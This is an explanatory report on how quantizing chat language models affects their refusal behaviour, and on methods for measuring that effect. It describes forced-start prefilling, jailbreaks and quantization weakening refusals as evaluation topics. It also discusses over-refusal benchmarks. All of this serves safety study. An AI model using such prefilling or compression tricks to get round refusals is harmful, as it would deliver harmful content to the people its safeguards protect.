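# Trade-offs between compression and safety behaviour in quantized language models

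## How quantization changes a chat model

Quantization shrinks a trained neural network by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Large language models usually have 16 bits per number after training. Quantization reduces this to 8, 4 or sometimes 3 bits, and a model that needed a data-centre card may then run on a laptop. Rounding the numbers to fit loses information. A quantized chat model can write almost as fluently as the full-precision model but answer harmful requests that the full-precision model refused, or refuse harmless ones that it answered. In this report, the *original* is the 16-bit chat model, and a *build* is a quantized copy of it made with a particular method, bit width and settings.

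### From weights to refusals

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies it by large tables of numbers called weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. The numbers the layers produce for a given prompt are called activations, and each position in the list is called a channel. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into output probabilities. The software picks the next token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the stack again.

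Training on a large body of text yields a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Given a request for help with a crime, it may continue the text as if completing a web page. Developers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning it on requests paired with good answers (instruction tuning), and these pairs can include harmful requests met with a refusal. In preference training, people or another model compare answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chat models differ in how much of this training they have had. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) worked with five chat models and note that one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, was released without explicit safety fine-tuning.

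Fine-tuning teaches a chat model to refuse by adjusting the same weights that encode grammar and facts, normally without adding a separate refusal component. It makes the tokens that begin a refusal more probable than those that begin an answer when the prompt is harmful. Quantization rounds the weights, which changes those probabilities along with all the others.

### Rounding to a grid

Most of the methods below share one formula, which Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, gives in this form:

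q = clip(round(w / s) + z, q_min, q_max)

ŵ = s · (q − z)

Here w is a weight and s is the scale, the step between neighbouring values on the grid. The zero-point z is an integer that shifts the grid to cover a range of weights that isn't centred on zero, and the clip moves any code outside the allowed range to the nearest end. The file stores the small integer q. When the model runs, it computes with ŵ, which is close to w but seldom equal to it.

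In the symmetric version, z is zero and the weight with the largest magnitude in the group sets the step s = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1), where N is the number of bits. With 4 bits, the divisor is 7, so a group with the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04 has a step of 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. Adding a fifth weight of 2.10 to the group increases the step to 2.10 / 7 = 0.30.

| Weight | Code at step 0.10 | Restored value | Code at step 0.30 | Restored value |
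|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.60 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.30 | −1 | −0.30 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2.10 | absent | absent | 7 | 2.10 |

The outlier is represented exactly, while 0.12 rounds to zero and 0.70 shrinks by a seventh. By coincidence, −0.31 rounds to the same value both times because it is close to a multiple of either step. The sum of squared errors over the four original weights rises from 0.0021 to 0.0261, about twelvefold. The usual approximation treats rounding error as evenly spread across one step, which gives it a variance of s²/12, so tripling the step should multiply the squared error by nine, roughly in line with the toy group. By the same approximation, one extra bit halves the step and cuts the variance to a quarter.

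An asymmetric grid uses a zero-point so that its codes cover only the range the weights occupy, with a step size of s = (max − min) / (2^N − 1). For the first four weights, the step is 1.01 / 15, or about 0.067, which is finer than 0.10. However, the asymmetric grid does little to reduce the outlier's effect.

### Groups, bits per weight and memory

Letting fewer weights share a scale helps against outliers. Instead of using one scale for a whole matrix or for each row, a method can divide the rows into groups of, say, 128 or 32 neighbouring weights and store a scale for each group. An outlier then reduces precision only within its own group. The additional scales take space, so a "4-bit" file averages somewhat more than four bits per weight. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, put the overhead at about 0.02 bits per weight for groups of 1,024 and about 0.15 bits for groups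 of 128.

A model with 7 billion weights needs 14 GB to store them at 16 bits (two bytes) each, 7 GB at 8 bits, and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Storing a scale for every 128 weights raises the 4-bit figure to about 3.6 GB. Running the model takes further memory for activations and for the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens. Quantizing only the weights does not reduce this additional memory.

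### Weights only, or activations too

The notation W4A16 means 4 bits per weight and 16 per activation. This is weight-only quantization. The software expands each weight back to 16 bits just before multiplying with it, so the amount of arithmetic doesn't fall. The model runs faster because it fetches fewer bytes from memory, and those fetches are the bottleneck when a model writes one token at a time. Frantar and colleagues ran a 3-bit version of OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights, on a single graphics card, and it was about 3.25 times as fast as the 16-bit version on five cards.

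W8A8 and W4A4 builds also quantize the activations, so that the processor can multiply small integers directly. This is harder to do well because activations change with every prompt. Their step size has to come either from sample text in advance (static quantization) or from the values themselves as the model produces them (dynamic quantization, which *OneComp* (2026) treats as the normal case).

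Activations also contain outliers far more extreme than the 2.10 in the example. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports values about 100 times larger than most of the rest, in the same few channels for every token. If the whole table shares one 8-bit step, an ordinary channel has only two or three distinct levels. In the paper's test on OPT-66B, using a separate 8-bit step for each token reduced average accuracy over four tasks from 69.5% to 32.9%. With a separate step for each channel, accuracy was 69.4%. However, a matrix multiplication sums over the channels, and fast integer hardware cannot apply a different scale to each term during that sum. Much of the later work on quantization tries to get around this limitation.

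### Post-training quantization

Post-training quantization (PTQ) quantizes a finished model with little or no further training. The simplest form, round-to-nearest (RTN), applies the formula to each weight separately and needs no calibration text. It works well at 8 bits, but at 3 bits it raised OPT-175B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8.34 to about 7,300 in tests by Frantar and colleagues.

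To do better than RTN, a method needs some way of telling which rounding errors matter. The usual answer is to run a small sample of text, the calibration set, through the model and record the inputs X that reach each layer. The method then looks for quantized weights Ŵ that minimise the squared reconstruction error

‖WX − ŴX‖²

which is the total squared distance between the layer's old and new outputs on that text. The samples are small and generic. Frantar and colleagues used 128 stretches of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of crawled web pages; Xiao and colleagues used 512 sentences from the Pile, another general text collection. Nothing in the objective refers to refusal. A harmful request affects the result only if one happens to turn up in the sample.

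**GPTQ** rounds a weight matrix one column at a time. After each column, it measures the error caused by rounding and adjusts the remaining columns to cancel as much of it as possible on the calibration inputs. It calculates the size of each adjustment from the matrix XXᵀ, which records how strongly the inputs vary together. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, both have weight 0.14, and the grid has a step of 0.10. The original layer multiplies the shared input by 0.28. RTN rounds both weights to 0.10, so the quantized layer multiplies it by 0.20. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.10, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.18 to 0.20, which gives a multiplier of 0.30. The second weight ends up farther from its original value than it would under RTN, but the layer's output is closer to the original.

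An earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, made the same kind of correction one weight at a time, in the best order for each row. Frantar and colleagues found that the order hardly matters in large layers. If all rows use the same order, they can share the slow part of the computation, which made it possible to quantize a 175-billion-weight model in about four hours on one graphics card. OPT-175B had a perplexity of 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3 bits.

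**AWQ** avoids that kind of compensation. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) argue that GPTQ can fit its calibration text too closely, and they base their method on the observation that a small share of the weights matters much more than the rest. Rounding all of OPT-6.7B to 3 bits gave a perplexity of 23.54, against 10.86 for the original model. Keeping 1% of the channels at 16 bits reduced this to 11.39 when they chose the channels by the size of the activations, but only to 22.37 when they chose by the size of the weights. Choosing at random gave 24.23.

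Storing 16-bit and 3-bit weights side by side is awkward for hardware, so AWQ gets a similar effect by scaling. It multiplies the weights of an important channel by some s greater than 1 and divides the channel's activations by the same s. The group's rounding step usually stays the same because another weight sets it, so the division shrinks the rounding error on the important weights. Doubling the weights in those channels brought perplexity to 11.92. Quadrupling them was slightly worse, at 12.36, because the step changed in about a fifth of the groups, which increased the rounding error on the other weights there. AWQ therefore sets each channel's s to the channel's average activation size raised to a power between 0 and 1, and searches for the power that changes the layer's output least. This means AWQ also uses calibration text, but it takes far less information from it than GPTQ does.

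People who run models on their own machines are most likely to encounter **the GGUF formats**. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. Its older 4-bit type, Q4_0, essentially uses symmetric rounding in blocks of 32 weights, and Q4_1 adds a stored offset for each block. The newer K-quants divide each super-block of 256 weights into smaller groups and often quantize the groups' scales as well; some variants also mix bit widths. The I-quants replace each small group of weights (usually eight) with an index into a table of reference vectors. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) reports that the developers never explicitly described the design of the K-quants, and that llama.cpp's tools have since adopted techniques from GPTQ and AWQ.

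The names of these formats only roughly indicate their size. Kurt converted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into 13 of them and gives about 4.5 bits per weight for Q4_K_M, but the measured file is 69.41% smaller than the 16-bit one, which implies about 4.9 bits per weight. Part of the difference presumably comes from the tensors that llama.cpp leaves at higher precision. The last two columns below are calculated from Kurt's measured sizes, and the final column applies the same average bits per weight to a model with 7 billion weights.

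| Format | Cut in file size (Kurt) | Implied bits per weight | Memory for 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | none | 16.0 | 14.0 GB |
| Q8_0 | 46.87% | 8.5 | 7.4 GB |
| Q6_K | 58.98% | 6.6 | 5.7 GB |
| Q4_K_M | 69.41% | 4.9 | 4.3 GB |
| Q4_0 | 71.03% | 4.6 | 4.1 GB |
| Q3_K_S | 77.23% | 3.6 | 3.2 GB |

### Rescaling and rotating before rounding

AWQ's scaling is one case of a more general device, the equivalent transformation. Take any invertible matrix T. Multiplying T by its inverse gives the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so

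WX = W(TT⁻¹)X = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

Replacing a layer's weights W with WT and its inputs X with T⁻¹X, where T is an invertible matrix, leaves the layer's output exactly the same before quantization. The quantized model computes Q(WT) · Q(T⁻¹X), where Q stands for quantization. This product depends on T, because T determines which numbers the rounding grid has to cover. The choice of T therefore affects only how much rounding error there is and where it falls. T⁻¹ can often be merged into the preceding layer's weights, in which case it adds no computation when the model runs.

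SmoothQuant uses a diagonal T, which simply rescales each channel. It divides the activations of channel j by

s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α)

and multiplies the matching weights by the same number. With α = 0.5, a channel whose activations reach 64 and whose weights reach 1 gets s = 8, and both then reach 8. The outlier has not gone away; the weights now carry half of the problem. That is a good bargain at 8 bits. At 4 bits it often isn't, and *Rotated Runtime Smooth* (2024) gives three reasons: scales fixed on calibration text may not fit a new prompt, 4-bit weights have no room for the difficulty moved onto them, and some spikes appear outside the usual channels. Measurements with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, are mixed. On LLaMA-2 7B, SmoothQuant scored 58.9 on average over eight reasoning tasks and plain RTN 62.4 (the original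 scored 66.9), but on the 13B model SmoothQuant was ahead by 63.6 to 57.3. The technique has not died out, in any case. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) applies it, with the same α of 0.5, before rounding to a 4-bit floating-point format.

A rotation spreads an outlier across all channels instead of moving it from activations to weights. It usually uses a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. A 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix turns the activations (8, 0, 0, 0) into four values of size 4, which halves the quantization step. In a list of 4,096 values, a lone outlier shrinks by a factor of 64. Liu and colleagues measured the effect with kurtosis, which is higher for distributions with heavier tails. In many layers of LLaMA-2 7B, kurtosis exceeded 200 before rotation. After rotation, it was about 3, the value for a normal distribution.

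*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) showed how to carry a rotation through the whole network. Between blocks, the model divides each activation list by its length. Rotating a list does not change its length, so the rotation is preserved through this step and the next weight matrix can undo it. QuaRot merges a randomized Hadamard rotation into the weights and applies a few more rotations inside the blocks while the model runs. It then quantizes the weights with GPTQ and the activations with RTN. With weights, activations and key-value cache all at 4 bits, LLaMA-2 70B's perplexity rose by at most 0.47.

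The choice of rotation matters a good deal. Liu and colleagues tried 100 random rotations for LLaMA-2 7B at W4A4, and the best build beat the worst by 13 points of average accuracy. Even among random Hadamard matrices, the spread reached 6 points. All of these networks were equivalent before rounding, and all are labelled W4A4, so the bit width alone is not enough to describe a build, and even the random seed is one of its settings. *Activation Denoising* (2026) keeps the seed fixed across its experiments so that every comparison uses the same rotations.

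SpinQuant, by Liu and colleagues, optimises two of the rotations rather than drawing them at random. It keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the rotations for 100 steps on 800 samples of Wikipedia text to lower the quantized network's prediction loss. It uses this loss instead of layer-by-layer reconstruction error to learn the rotations, but GPTQ still does the final rounding of the weights with its usual objective. *OSTQuant* (2025) learns pairs of rotations and channel scales and merges them into the weights. At W4A4, some transformation of this sort seems nearly indispensable. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, Wee and colleagues measured perplexities of 118 for RTN and 61 for GPTQ, compared with between 8 and 9 for QuaRot, SpinQuant and OSTQuant, and 7.2 for the original model.

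### Quantization-aware training and regularisation

Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates rounding during training or fine-tuning so that the weights can settle at values where rounding does the least harm. Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. QAT therefore substitutes an approximate gradient, commonly by treating the step function as a straight line when computing the updates.

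Quantization-aware training requires extra data and computing time, so, as Lin and colleagues note, people usually quantize large models with PTQ. The extra training also doesn't guarantee a better quantized model. SpinQuant's own developers report that with weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits, LLM-QAT, a quantization-aware method, left LLaMA-2 7B 22 points below the original's average accuracy, while SpinQuant, a PTQ method, left it 2.9 points below. A developer can also combine the two approaches by training a model for a particular llama.cpp format and releasing the result as an ordinary GGUF file.

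Both PTQ and QAT minimise some objective, and an objective can take on a second aim. The standard device is regularisation, which adds a second term with a weight in front of it:

objective = error + λ · penalty

The number λ is the regularisation strength. At zero the penalty has no influence, and as λ grows the method accepts more error in exchange for less penalty. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models*, use the device against a side effect already visible in the GPTQ example, where a weight drifted away from its original value for the sake of the calibration text. In its basic form their objective is

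‖WX − ŴX‖² + λ‖Ŵ − W‖²

If the squared inputs sum to 1, rounding the two weights of 0.14 with compensation, to 0.10 and 0.20, gives a reconstruction error of 0.0004 and a drift of 0.0052. Plain rounding, to 0.10 and 0.10, gives an error of 0.0064 and a drift of 0.0032. The compensated pair has the lower total when λ is below 3, and plain rounding does when λ is above 3. Raising λ further doesn't change the rounding, because no pair on the grid is closer to the original weights.

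A real layer has millions of weights, and the trade-off is more gradual. On LLaMA-2 7B at W4A16, Zhao and colleagues found that increasing λ reduced drift but raised reconstruction error. Average accuracy over eight tasks was highest at a moderate λ.

The penalty can apply to something other than the weights. Wee and colleagues penalise a quantized model for resembling the chat model's base model, and they write the strength of this penalty as α. In SmoothQuant and AWQ, α instead means how strongly the method rescales each channel.

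## How language quality and safety are measured

A safety penalty is worth adding to the quantization objective if it protects refusals without reducing fluency too much. Checking this requires at least one measure of language quality and one of safety. Researchers have several of each, and a quantized model can appear unchanged on one measure but clearly different on another.

### Perplexity

Perplexity condenses the probabilities that a model gives to the successive tokens of a text into one number:

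PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

Here T is the number of tokens, the sum runs over all of them, and the logarithm is natural. The exponent is the average negative log-likelihood, in nats per token. If a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a uniform choice among four tokens at each step. Lower perplexity is better, and perfect prediction gives 1.

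An increase of d nats per token in cross-entropy loss multiplies perplexity by e^d. Kaya (2026) measured this increase in chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* At 4 bits, the loss rose by 0.038 nats for Llama-3.2-3B, which raises perplexity by about 4%, and by 0.144 nats for Qwen2.5-3B, which raises it by about 15%. For an artificial copy of the Llama model with half the 4-bit rounding error, the loss rose by 0.005 nats, which raises perplexity by 0.5%.

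Those losses are measured on the original models' own replies to 200 harmless prompts. An original model predicts its own replies very well, so Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity on them is only about 1.4. Wee and colleagues report a perplexity of 7.23 for LLaMA-3.1-8B on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Two perplexities are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, tokenized the same way.

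Errors can also cancel. Suppose a build gives the four tokens above the probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Every probability has doubled or halved, but the perplexity is still 4. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) plotted the changes token by token on Wikipedia text and found a similar pattern, with the build's log-likelihoods looking like the original's with symmetric noise added. They are not certain that noise is an accurate description, but any symmetric change like this averages out in the perplexity.

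A further problem with perplexity is that it might improve if a quantized chat model drifted back towards its base model. LLaMA-3.1-8B's base model has a WikiText-2 perplexity of 6.14, lower than the chat model's 7.23, and Wee and colleagues report the same ordering for all three model families in their main comparison. Instruction and safety training evidently made these models slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia.

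### Distance from the original

Perplexity scores each model separately against a text. Other measures compare the build's probabilities directly with the original's. At one position in a text, with p(v) and q(v) as the probabilities that the original and the build give to token v, the two main ones are

KL = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

TV = ½ · Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

Researchers use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and total variation to compare the next-token probabilities of the quantized and original models, averaging each measure over token positions. Neither measure can be negative, so a gain at one token can't offset a loss at another.

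Suppose the original model begins a reply with "Sorry" with probability 0.55 and "Sure" with probability 0.45, and a quantized build swaps these probabilities. Total variation is 0.10, KL is 0.020, and the most likely word changes. In another reply, the original gives the two words probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the build gives them 0.85 and 0.15. The most likely word stays the same, even though total variation is still 0.10 and KL is higher, at 0.051.

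Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested how well each measure tracks the share of positions where the most likely token changes. Over 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models, the median ratio of that share to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. The share tracked only the square root of KL, with a conversion factor that varied fourfold between models and texts, which matters when comparing KL figures from different papers. When Felicio paired compression methods tested on different models and texts, the method with the lower KL changed more tokens in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for the method with the lower total variation. The test texts were mostly mathematics problems, exam questions, Wikipedia passages and code, so the result may not hold for the first words of a refusal.

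### Task accuracy and changed answers

Researchers usually measure general ability by accuracy on multiple-choice tests, which a model can do well on without writing a sentence. The prompt contains no worked examples in a zero-shot test and five in a five-shot test. On MMLU, an exam-style test with four options, the model produces a letter. On tests such as HellaSwag and PIQA, the software calculates the probability the model assigns to each option, adjusts for length, and picks the highest.

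Wee and colleagues average accuracy over 11 zero-shot tasks. When they quantized LLaMA-3.1-8B to W4A4 (4-bit weights and activations) by plain rounding, the average fell from 68.0% to 34.9%. That average combines tasks on which guessing would earn very different scores. WinoGrande offers two options, so the quantized model's 49.2% is about what guessing would score. On LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage, so guessing would score near zero, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 11.4%.

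A quantized model's average accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its individual answers change. Dutta and colleagues tried six quantization schemes on seven tests, and accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original model's. Yet up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they called flips. They attribute the balance between the two directions to wrong answers being easier to change. This offsets the fact that any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer on a four-option question has only about one chance in three of becoming right. On MMLU, the gap in probability between Llama-2-70B-chat's first and second choices averaged 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A 4-bit AWQ build of the model changed 3.8% of the right answers and 9.5% of the wrong ones.

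### Safety knowledge

*SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) uses the same multiple-choice format to test safety. Its 11,435 questions, in Chinese and English, come from existing datasets, school and other exams, and ChatGPT, with human checks. The seven categories are offensiveness, unfairness and bias, physical health, mental health, illegal activities, ethics and morality, and privacy and property. Answers are easy to score and require no judgement about free text.

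Random guessing scores 36.7% overall, ranging from 26.0% for illegal activities to 49.9% for unfairness and bias because the questions differ in how many options they offer. A build that has stopped working therefore scores near this level, not zero. Wee and colleagues' W4A4 builds of LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 37.5% with RTN and 36.6% with GPTQ, and the GPTQ build scored 25.8% on illegal activities. The original model scored 62.6% overall, and even the base model scored 50.3%. Wee and colleagues call the fall from the original's score a catastrophic drop in safety, but the two builds also had very high perplexity and were probably guessing.

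SafetyBench scores depend on the test set-up. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 58.8% for Llama-2-7B-chat on the English questions with no worked examples, while Wee and colleagues report 50.0% for the same model. Safety training also doesn't raise scores in every category. On offensiveness, LLaMA-3.1-8B's base model scored 69.4% and its chat model scored 56.8%.

The larger question is whether a model that knows the safe answer also acts safely. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 70 difficult questions as ordinary user queries and checked by hand whether six models replied safely. Accuracy on the original questions correlated at 0.91 with the share of safe replies to the open-ended queries, and Wee and colleagues treat SafetyBench as a reliable proxy partly because of evidence like this. This is thin support for comparing a build with its original, because the six models ranged from 22.9%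 to 78.6% in accuracy, a far wider spread than most builds show, and the weakest still replied safely to 75.7% of the open-ended queries. The example Zhang and colleagues print is also about keeping food from drying out in a microwave, which gives a model nothing to refuse. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) treats SafetyBench as a complement to tests with adversarial prompts, which seems the right use for it.

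### Harmful requests

Evaluators test a model's behaviour by sending it harmful requests and examining its responses. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model refuses. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain harmful content, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The two rates need not add up to 100%. For example, both are near zero for a model that writes gibberish, because it neither refuses requests nor produces harmful content.

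Quantization can affect a model's safety knowledge and its behaviour differently. Wee and colleagues plotted SafetyBench accuracy against attack success on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, for versions of Qwen2-7B. Most of the standard quantization methods did worse on at least one of the two measures.

Either rate depends heavily on whether the test supplies the start of the reply. Kaya sent 562 harmful requests to the original Qwen2.5-3B, and 1.6% of the replies were harmful. With what Kaya calls a forced start, where the software supplies the first tokens of a compliant reply, the rate rose to 10.9% with two tokens and 18.0% with eight. A forced start brings more replies close to the line between refusing and complying. This is useful because only nine replies were harmful without it, which leaves very little room to observe an improvement. It isn't a realistic attack on a model that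 someone runs at home, since that person could remove the safety training directly.

### Harmless requests

A model that refuses every prompt has a perfect refusal rate but is useless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for excessive refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, some place violence in a video game, and some ask for the definition of a crime. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". These show whether a model complies with requests it should refuse. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, refused almost none of the safe prompts but also complied with very unsafe ones.

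Röttger and colleagues distinguish full refusal from partial refusal, in which the model refuses and answers in the same reply. Llama-2-70B-chat fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Without its original system prompt, the instructions placed before each conversation, it fully refused 14% and partially refused 15.6%. A comparison of a quantized model with its original therefore has to use the same system prompt and the same rule for counting partial refusals.

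XSTest counts any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate, so it can't detect a build that complies but answers badly. Its prompts are also single plain sentences. Kaya added 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. One 4-bit build refused more of these than its original model did, although the two refused XSTest's safe prompts about equally often.

### Labelling the replies

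The simplest way to decide whether each reply is a refusal is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". In the XSTest study, nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals used one stock sentence, but other models refused at length and in varied words. When asked about killing time at an airport, Llama-2 declined to suggest anything harmful and then listed pleasant ways to pass the time. A keyword search would count that reply as a refusal, even though it answered the question. The search can also miscount if a build only changes how it phrases its refusals. It fails altogether with a forced start, because the supplied tokens fill the part of the reply where the phrase would appear.

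Many studies now use a second language model as a judge. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, used Gemma 3 12B as the main judge and flagged any build where the judge's refusal rate differed from a keyword pattern's by 20 percentage points or more. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with the main judge on 89.9% of them, so the labels don't depend much on which of the two models assigns them. The two models could still make the same mistakes, and Kadadekar had no human labels to check them against.

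Kaya did compare a judge with a human. The judge was a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-14B, and Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand without knowing which build had written each one. After weighting to represent all the prompts, the two agreed on 78%, 81% and 90% of replies for Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Raw agreement flatters a judge when most replies belong to one class, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

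κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both labellers assigned their labels at random, at the rates they actually used. Kappa was 0.50, 0.60 and 0.52. For Qwen3-4B, chance alone would have produced about 79% agreement, so 90% is less impressive than it sounds. Kaya had set 0.60 as the minimum in advance, and two of the models fell short of it. By comparison, the human annotators of XSTest reached kappas of 0.89 to 0.97, though on replies to much simpler prompts.

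The judge's errors were mostly harmful replies that it labelled safe. It labelled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, counting the original and the 4-bit build together, while the human labels gave 38.3%. Much of the gap comes from the length limit. Kaya stopped every reply at 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit build's replies reached that point. Many began with something like a refusal, started to comply and broke off. The judge tended to label a reply harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself, whereas Kaya counted a reply that had clearly begun to deliver it. The judge and Kaya disagreed on 27.9% of the cut-off replies and 12.9% of the complete ones. The estimated effect of 4-bit quantization on this model is 6.2 points with the judge's labels and 19.4 with Kaya's. The human labels have weaknesses too, since Kaya was the only annotator and saw the two replies to each prompt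 side by side.

### Changed labels and net shifts

Suppose an original model and its quantized build each answer the same 400 harmful prompts. The build complies with 30 prompts that the original refused, and refuses another 30 that the original complied with. Labels have changed on 60 prompts, or 15%, but the refusal rate is the same, so the shift is zero. Someone who looked only at the first 30 could be alarmed by the lost refusals and miss the equal number gained. These changes are the same as the flips that Dutta and colleagues described, except that they occur in refusals instead of test answers.

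Kaya measured how much of this happens when quantization does almost nothing to the model. All replies used greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, and running two of the originals again on 100 prompts reproduced every reply exactly. Kaya then gave 8-bit builds the forced start:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss (nats per token) | −0.000 | +0.000 | +0.002 |
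| Replies identical to the original's | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| Labels changed | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Shift in harmful replies (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

All three intervals for the shift include zero. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures work out to about 54 changed labels among the 562 prompts, about 29 towards harm and 25 away from it. Kaya attributes the changes to replies near the boundary. A tiny difference in probability changes one early token, which changes the rest of the reply and sometimes its label.

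At 4 bits the share of changed labels was roughly twice as high, at 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%, but still not far above what ordinary sampling produces. When Kaya let the software pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, as most chat services do, two runs of the same original model disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. A changed label on a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that quantization had any effect.

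### Paired tests and equivalence margins

Because both models answer the same prompts, their labels can be compared in pairs with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where the two labels differ. If quantization has no net effect, each of these prompts is equally likely to have changed in either direction. The example with 30 changes each way therefore gives no evidence of a net effect. Suppose instead that 40 prompts change towards refusal and 20 towards compliance, lowering the compliance rate from 45% to 40%. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance only about once in 70 tries. An ordinary test that treats the two rates as coming from separate samples of 400 prompts gives a probability of about 0.15 and would miss the shift.

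Auditing many builds involves running many such tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in twenty will look significant even if nothing has changed. Kaya uses the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

To show that refusal stayed the same, a researcher has to choose in advance how large a shift would matter and then show that the true shift is probably smaller. A non-significant result isn't enough, since the test may have been too small to detect a shift. Kaya sets this equivalence margin at 5 points either way and requires the whole 90% interval to lie inside it. For 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B with a forced start, the judge's labels gave an interval from −3.0 to +3.0, which passes. The smaller set of human labels gave −9.1 to +10.7, which is compatible with both no change and a large one.

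### Reading safety against perplexity

A plot of safety against perplexity helps in choosing between quantization methods, provided that all the builds have the same bit width. If widths are mixed, the plot may mostly show that 8-bit builds beat 3-bit builds on both axes. The table gives the points for such a plot of LLaMA-3.1-8B, using perplexity and SafetyBench accuracy from Wee and colleagues. DuQuant is another method that rotates activations before rounding. The last column, calculated from their scores, sets random guessing at zero and the original model at 100%.

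| Model | Perplexity | SafetyBench | Share of above-chance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 7.23 | 62.6% | 100% |
| Base model | 6.14 | 50.3% | 53% |
| OSTQuant, W4A4 | 8.29 | 57.5% | 80% |
| SpinQuant, W4A4 | 8.57 | 54.9% | 70% |
| QuaRot, W4A4 | 8.81 | 54.8% | 70% |
| DuQuant, W4A4 | 9.22 | 51.6% | 58% |
| GPTQ, W4A4 | 60.80 | 36.6% | 0% |
| RTN, W4A4 | 118.39 | 37.5% | 3% |

With perplexity on the horizontal axis, better builds lie towards the upper left. A build that is worse than another on both axes can be ruled out, so a trade-off exists only among the builds that remain. Among the standard methods, OSTQuant's build is the best on both axes. The four working builds also rank in the same order on both measures, so the standard methods alone provide little evidence that perplexity and safety knowledge diverge. Wee and colleagues argue that they do, and their other results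 are better evidence for this. The base model has the best perplexity but scores 12 points below the original on SafetyBench. Their own build, made with a safety term, scores higher than OSTQuant's on SafetyBench but has slightly worse perplexity.

Small gaps on such a plot mean little. SpinQuant leads QuaRot by 0.1 points, or about 11 questions, but each row is a single build, and the choice of random rotation alone can change a W4A4 build's accuracy by far more than that. The choice of vertical axis also matters, because if it showed refusal rate instead of SafetyBench score, a build that refused every request would be at the top, and only a separate plot of over-refusal would show that it refuses harmless requests too.

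## What audits of ordinary quantized models have found

Standard quantization methods don't take refusals into account. Audits check how refusals change by giving ordinary quantized builds and their originals the same prompts and comparing the replies. Early audits disagreed about the direction of the change. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues found in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness, compared with coarser compression. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues review several other early studies in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025). In one, quantized versions of Vicuna 13B resisted complex jailbreaks better than the original. In another, on Qwen chat models with up to 72 billion weights, social biases hardly changed but truthfulness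 fell sharply at 2 bits. Many of these studies used multiple-choice questions, which don't test whether a model refuses.
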